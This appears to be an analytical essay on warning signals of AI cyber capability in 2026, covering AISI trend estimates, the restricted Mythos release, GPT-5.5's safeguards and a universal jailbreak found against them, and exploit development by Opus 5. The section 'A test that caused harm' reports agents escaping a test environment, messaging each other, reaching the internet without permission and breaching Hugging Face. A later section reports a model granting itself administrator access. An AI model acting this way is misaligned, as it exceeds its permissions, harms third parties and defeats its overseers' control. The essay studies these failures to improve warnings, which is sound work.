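In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* included the same figure. By February 2026, the estimate had dropped to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate makes the horizon 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times. But the February estimate was internal until AISI published it in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anyone who relied on the public figure that spring was planning for horizons a year ahead that were about half as long as the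 February estimate implied.

The new estimate didn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. Its weak point was that it included few long tasks. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours.

Developers were also running short of tests, as Anthropic had found with Claude Opus 4.6. As a precaution, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High classification on 5 February. It therefore began vetting people who wanted the model's strongest cyber functions, and had more than two months of practice by the time it released GPT-5.5.

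### An attack in 32 steps

AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

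Counting only finished attacks would have given no warning before Mythos, but the step count showed that models were getting close. If a model must complete the steps in order and all of them are equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of finishing. A model with that chance would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6's failures were weak evidence that the whole attack was out of reach. The calculation is crude, but it would have given a useful warning. For Mythos it predicts a 46% chance of finishing, well above the 30% that Mythos achieved, probably because some of the later steps are harder.

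These partial scores were probably available before Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) takes them from an AISI paper that covers models only up to Opus 4.6.

The simulation is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems. But the model was still improving when it reached the test's computing limit, so the result may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

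AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos before it received a newer one, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference between their results is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

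Epoch AI identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. AISI's pre-release test therefore measured a weaker model than the partners received, and AISI did not publish the stronger checkpoint's results until May.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

The public learned about Mythos because Anthropic accidentally left draft announcements open to anyone online. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described their contents on 27 March. The drafts called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned a slow release, starting with a small group of customers. Anthropic confirmed that it considered the model a "step change". Outsiders had this warning 11 days before the official announcement, but no test results to check the claims against.

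Anthropic had known about Mythos for longer, since Amodei says the company began withholding it in February. If staff had recognised the model's cyber ability by the end of that month, they had more than five weeks to decide what to do before partners received it.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The company also launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it intended to try out on a less dangerous Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes this explanation, thought the restriction a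 reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic's main worry was exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal testing had shown Mythos could combine exploits into complete attacks. Anthropic had therefore detected the ability by testing for it directly, before anyone outside the company had access to the model.

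On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient. This suggests that the response took at least nine weeks, and probably more, since Anthropic may have started work before April. Five weeks of warning would not have been enough for a safe general release. By restricting access, Anthropic could put the model to use while it built the remaining safeguards.

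In an interview quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Sam Altman described "fear-based marketing" as an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people. He scornfully compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to sell a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but Anthropic did stand to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful model.

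Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that it supported Anthropic's central claim. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Even the low end would be an unusually large gain. This calculation wasn't possible in early April because it relied partly on harder benchmarks released later.

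The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a widely used networking tool, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

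Curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Still, Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage there was mainly in judging which flaws were real and serious. A developer that tested only whether the model found flaws could therefore have missed this improvement.

### OpenAI releases GPT-5.5

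OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The company relied on safeguards that block dangerous cyber requests from everyone except people it has vetted. This gave many more customers access to the model's other abilities.

Whether this was safe depended on how well the safeguards worked. Before the release, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals on almost any topic. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem, and that outside testers it engaged confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no company should make such a decision alone.

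A determined group of attackers could spend far more than six hours. However, a jailbreak that works in a test may not work for long in practice, because OpenAI also monitors requests and can cut off suspicious users. A delay of a week or two to repeat AISI's test would have shown whether the repair held. OpenAI instead treated its own contractors' results as sufficient.

Transformer criticised Anthropic too. A leak involving Mythos that same week suggested that the company's security was not good enough for a model it considered so dangerous, and restricted access works only if the developer can keep everyone else out.

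On the evidence available in April, the two companies had made opposite decisions about similar models. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the early checkpoint of Mythos, and AISI rated GPT-5.5 the best model yet on individual cyber tasks. Later results covered the stronger checkpoint of Mythos that partners received, which was seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. The later evidence makes OpenAI's decision look less risky, but it can't show that the decision was well founded, because OpenAI did not have that evidence when it decided.

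Some sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is mildly reassuring, but it could mean that the safeguards worked, that the model was less dangerous than feared, or that attackers needed more time to learn how to use it.

### A test that caused harm

The next warning came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In July 2026, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that would block such work in its products. While trying to solve their tasks, the models, running as agents, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*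 (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to the prototype.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. But OpenAI had received several earlier warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Testing went on, and so did the messages | 46 days |
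| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | Agents had gained control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | 6 days |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face the next day and began containing it | None: 8 days after it began |

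Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong.

OpenAI could have stopped the test within a day of any of the first three signals. Its warning time was therefore far longer than its response time, so by the usual measure it had plenty of time. But the evidence was split among different people, much as Wohlstetter found at Pearl Harbor. An internal team had seen the agents' messages in May, yet in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not realise how significant they were.

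OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It picked out those signals after it knew the outcome, and its staff presumably dealt with many alarms that summer that led to nothing. There is little independent evidence on whether they should have acted sooner. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. All three early warnings fell outside that period.

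The public learned of these warnings gradually. On 5 August, OpenAI's researchers disclosed that the agents had first broken into the company's own testing infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The decision not to stop the test in June became public on 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

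Greater ability was only part of the cause. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their normal tools didn't work, and that some had received rewards after doing so. A high score on ExploitGym would have shown that a model could break into a network, but not that it would do so without being asked. A developer needs to know both before deciding how tightly to isolate a test.

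Starting a test can therefore be a lock-in point. Developers usually treat testing as the safe stage at which they find out what a model can do, but it isn't safe once a model can escape the test. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing.

### Opus 5 in outsiders' hands

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, researchers at the security company Hacktron were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme. They had tried to develop an attack with Claude Opus 4.8, but it "struggled across several sessions", according to their remarks quoted in TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. An agent running on Opus 5 produced a working exploit within hours. The researchers reached OpenAI's private code less than 72 hours after finding the flaw, then reported it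 and received $6,500. Hacktron lists their own account, *Hacking OpenAI*, in its *Security research & insights*.

The change seemed abrupt to the researchers, who discovered it on the day of release, but Anthropic had already measured it. *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital, quotes a test from Anthropic's published report on the model. Each model had 250 attempts to turn known browser crashes into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, in 88.4%. Outsiders who read these figures could have predicted that some attacks would become practical, but not which ones.

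The sixfold gain came even though, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. The gain probably came with better programming and more persistence on long tasks. Anthropic lists programming and long tasks among the areas where the new model improved most. A developer can't assume that a model will stay bad at cyberattacks just because it wasn't trained to carry them out.

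Hacktron's experience is not a fair comparison of the two models. The researchers had learned from their failures with Opus 4.8 before they tried Opus 5. They also used a version of Claude for vetted security professionals, whereas the ordinary version of Opus 5 blocks requests to write exploits. A fair test would give both models the same starting information, tools and number of attempts.

In such a test, a developer could record how much human help each new model needs on the same task. That amount should fall before a model can do the task alone, which would give the developer some warning. In an earlier project, a Hacktron researcher spent about 20 hours over a week helping an earlier Claude Opus model past dead ends while it wrote a browser exploit. The attack on OpenAI took only a few hours of human time, but the tasks were different, so the two figures don't make a trend.

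### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's tests in July also gave an early sign of what its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could do. On 19 July, an internal model from the same family gave itself administrator access to some of the company's systems, according to Axios. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused some work on it.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. Because it started adding protections while the evidence was still uncertain, it had 27 days to prepare instead of the two it would have had if it had waited for confirmation.

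OpenAI had first classified a model as High less than seven months earlier, in February. A company that expected the same interval between later levels could easily be wrong, because the levels are not evenly spaced and the February classification was only a precaution.

Astra's score on Epoch's general index was on trend, so nobody could have inferred from it that the model had crossed the threshold. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own classification until AISI published its cyber results, well after the rollout began.

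### Which methods gave warning

Testing directly for a specific ability worked best. Anthropic learned that Mythos could develop exploits by asking it to develop them. By counting completed steps, AISI could see progress on the long attack before any model had finished it. These tests were possible because people had worried about AI-assisted hacking for years.

AISI's trend correctly showed that progress had sped up, but it did not predict how capable the April models would be. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the trend, and the test could not measure by how much. Even with limited compute, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

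General measures were even less useful. On one view, Mythos was close to trend overall, and people who called it a leap were looking mainly at cybersecurity or comparing it with Anthropic's earlier models. AISI calculated from METR's software results that adding Mythos shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had only caught up on Epoch's general index fits this view. However, Forecasting AI Futures estimated a much larger gain, and METR's tasks are too short to rule out a larger jump. A developer that saw only a small departure from trend on a general measure would still have had little reason to expect a seven-month lead in cybersecurity.

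The public got no warning from training loss, because OpenAI did not publish its figures until November. If the company had stated in advance the loss at which it expected new cyber abilities, outsiders could have tested that prediction against each new model.

Monitoring produced the earliest alarms before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had not decided in advance which alarms would stop a test. If it had a rule stopping any run after unauthorised internet access until a named person reviewed it, that rule would have applied in May.

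| Signal | Date in 2026 | Warning time | Decision | Assumption overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's doubling time falls to 4.7 months | February | At least 38 days before partners received Mythos, but only inside AISI | AISI publishes the estimate in May | Cyber ability will keep growing at its earlier rate |
| OpenAI cannot rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex | By 5 February | Not published for this model; over two months before GPT-5.5 | Release with precautions | Tests can show that a new model is below High |
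| Anthropic finds that Mythos can develop complete attacks | Before 7 April | Probably several weeks; 11 days for the public after the leak | Restricted release | Existing safeguards are enough for the next model |
| AISI gets past GPT-5.5's safeguards | April | Not published | General release after a repair AISI could not verify | The original safeguards can withstand experts |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during tests | 26 May | 46 days before the break-in began | Testing continues | The test environment can contain the model |
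| Opus 5 develops exploits six times as often as Opus 4.8 | By 24 July | Not published | General release with exploit requests blocked | A model not trained for attacks will stay bad at them |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 7 August | 27 days before the rollout | Some work pauses; release begins on 3 September | OpenAI will update its framework before a model reaches Critical |
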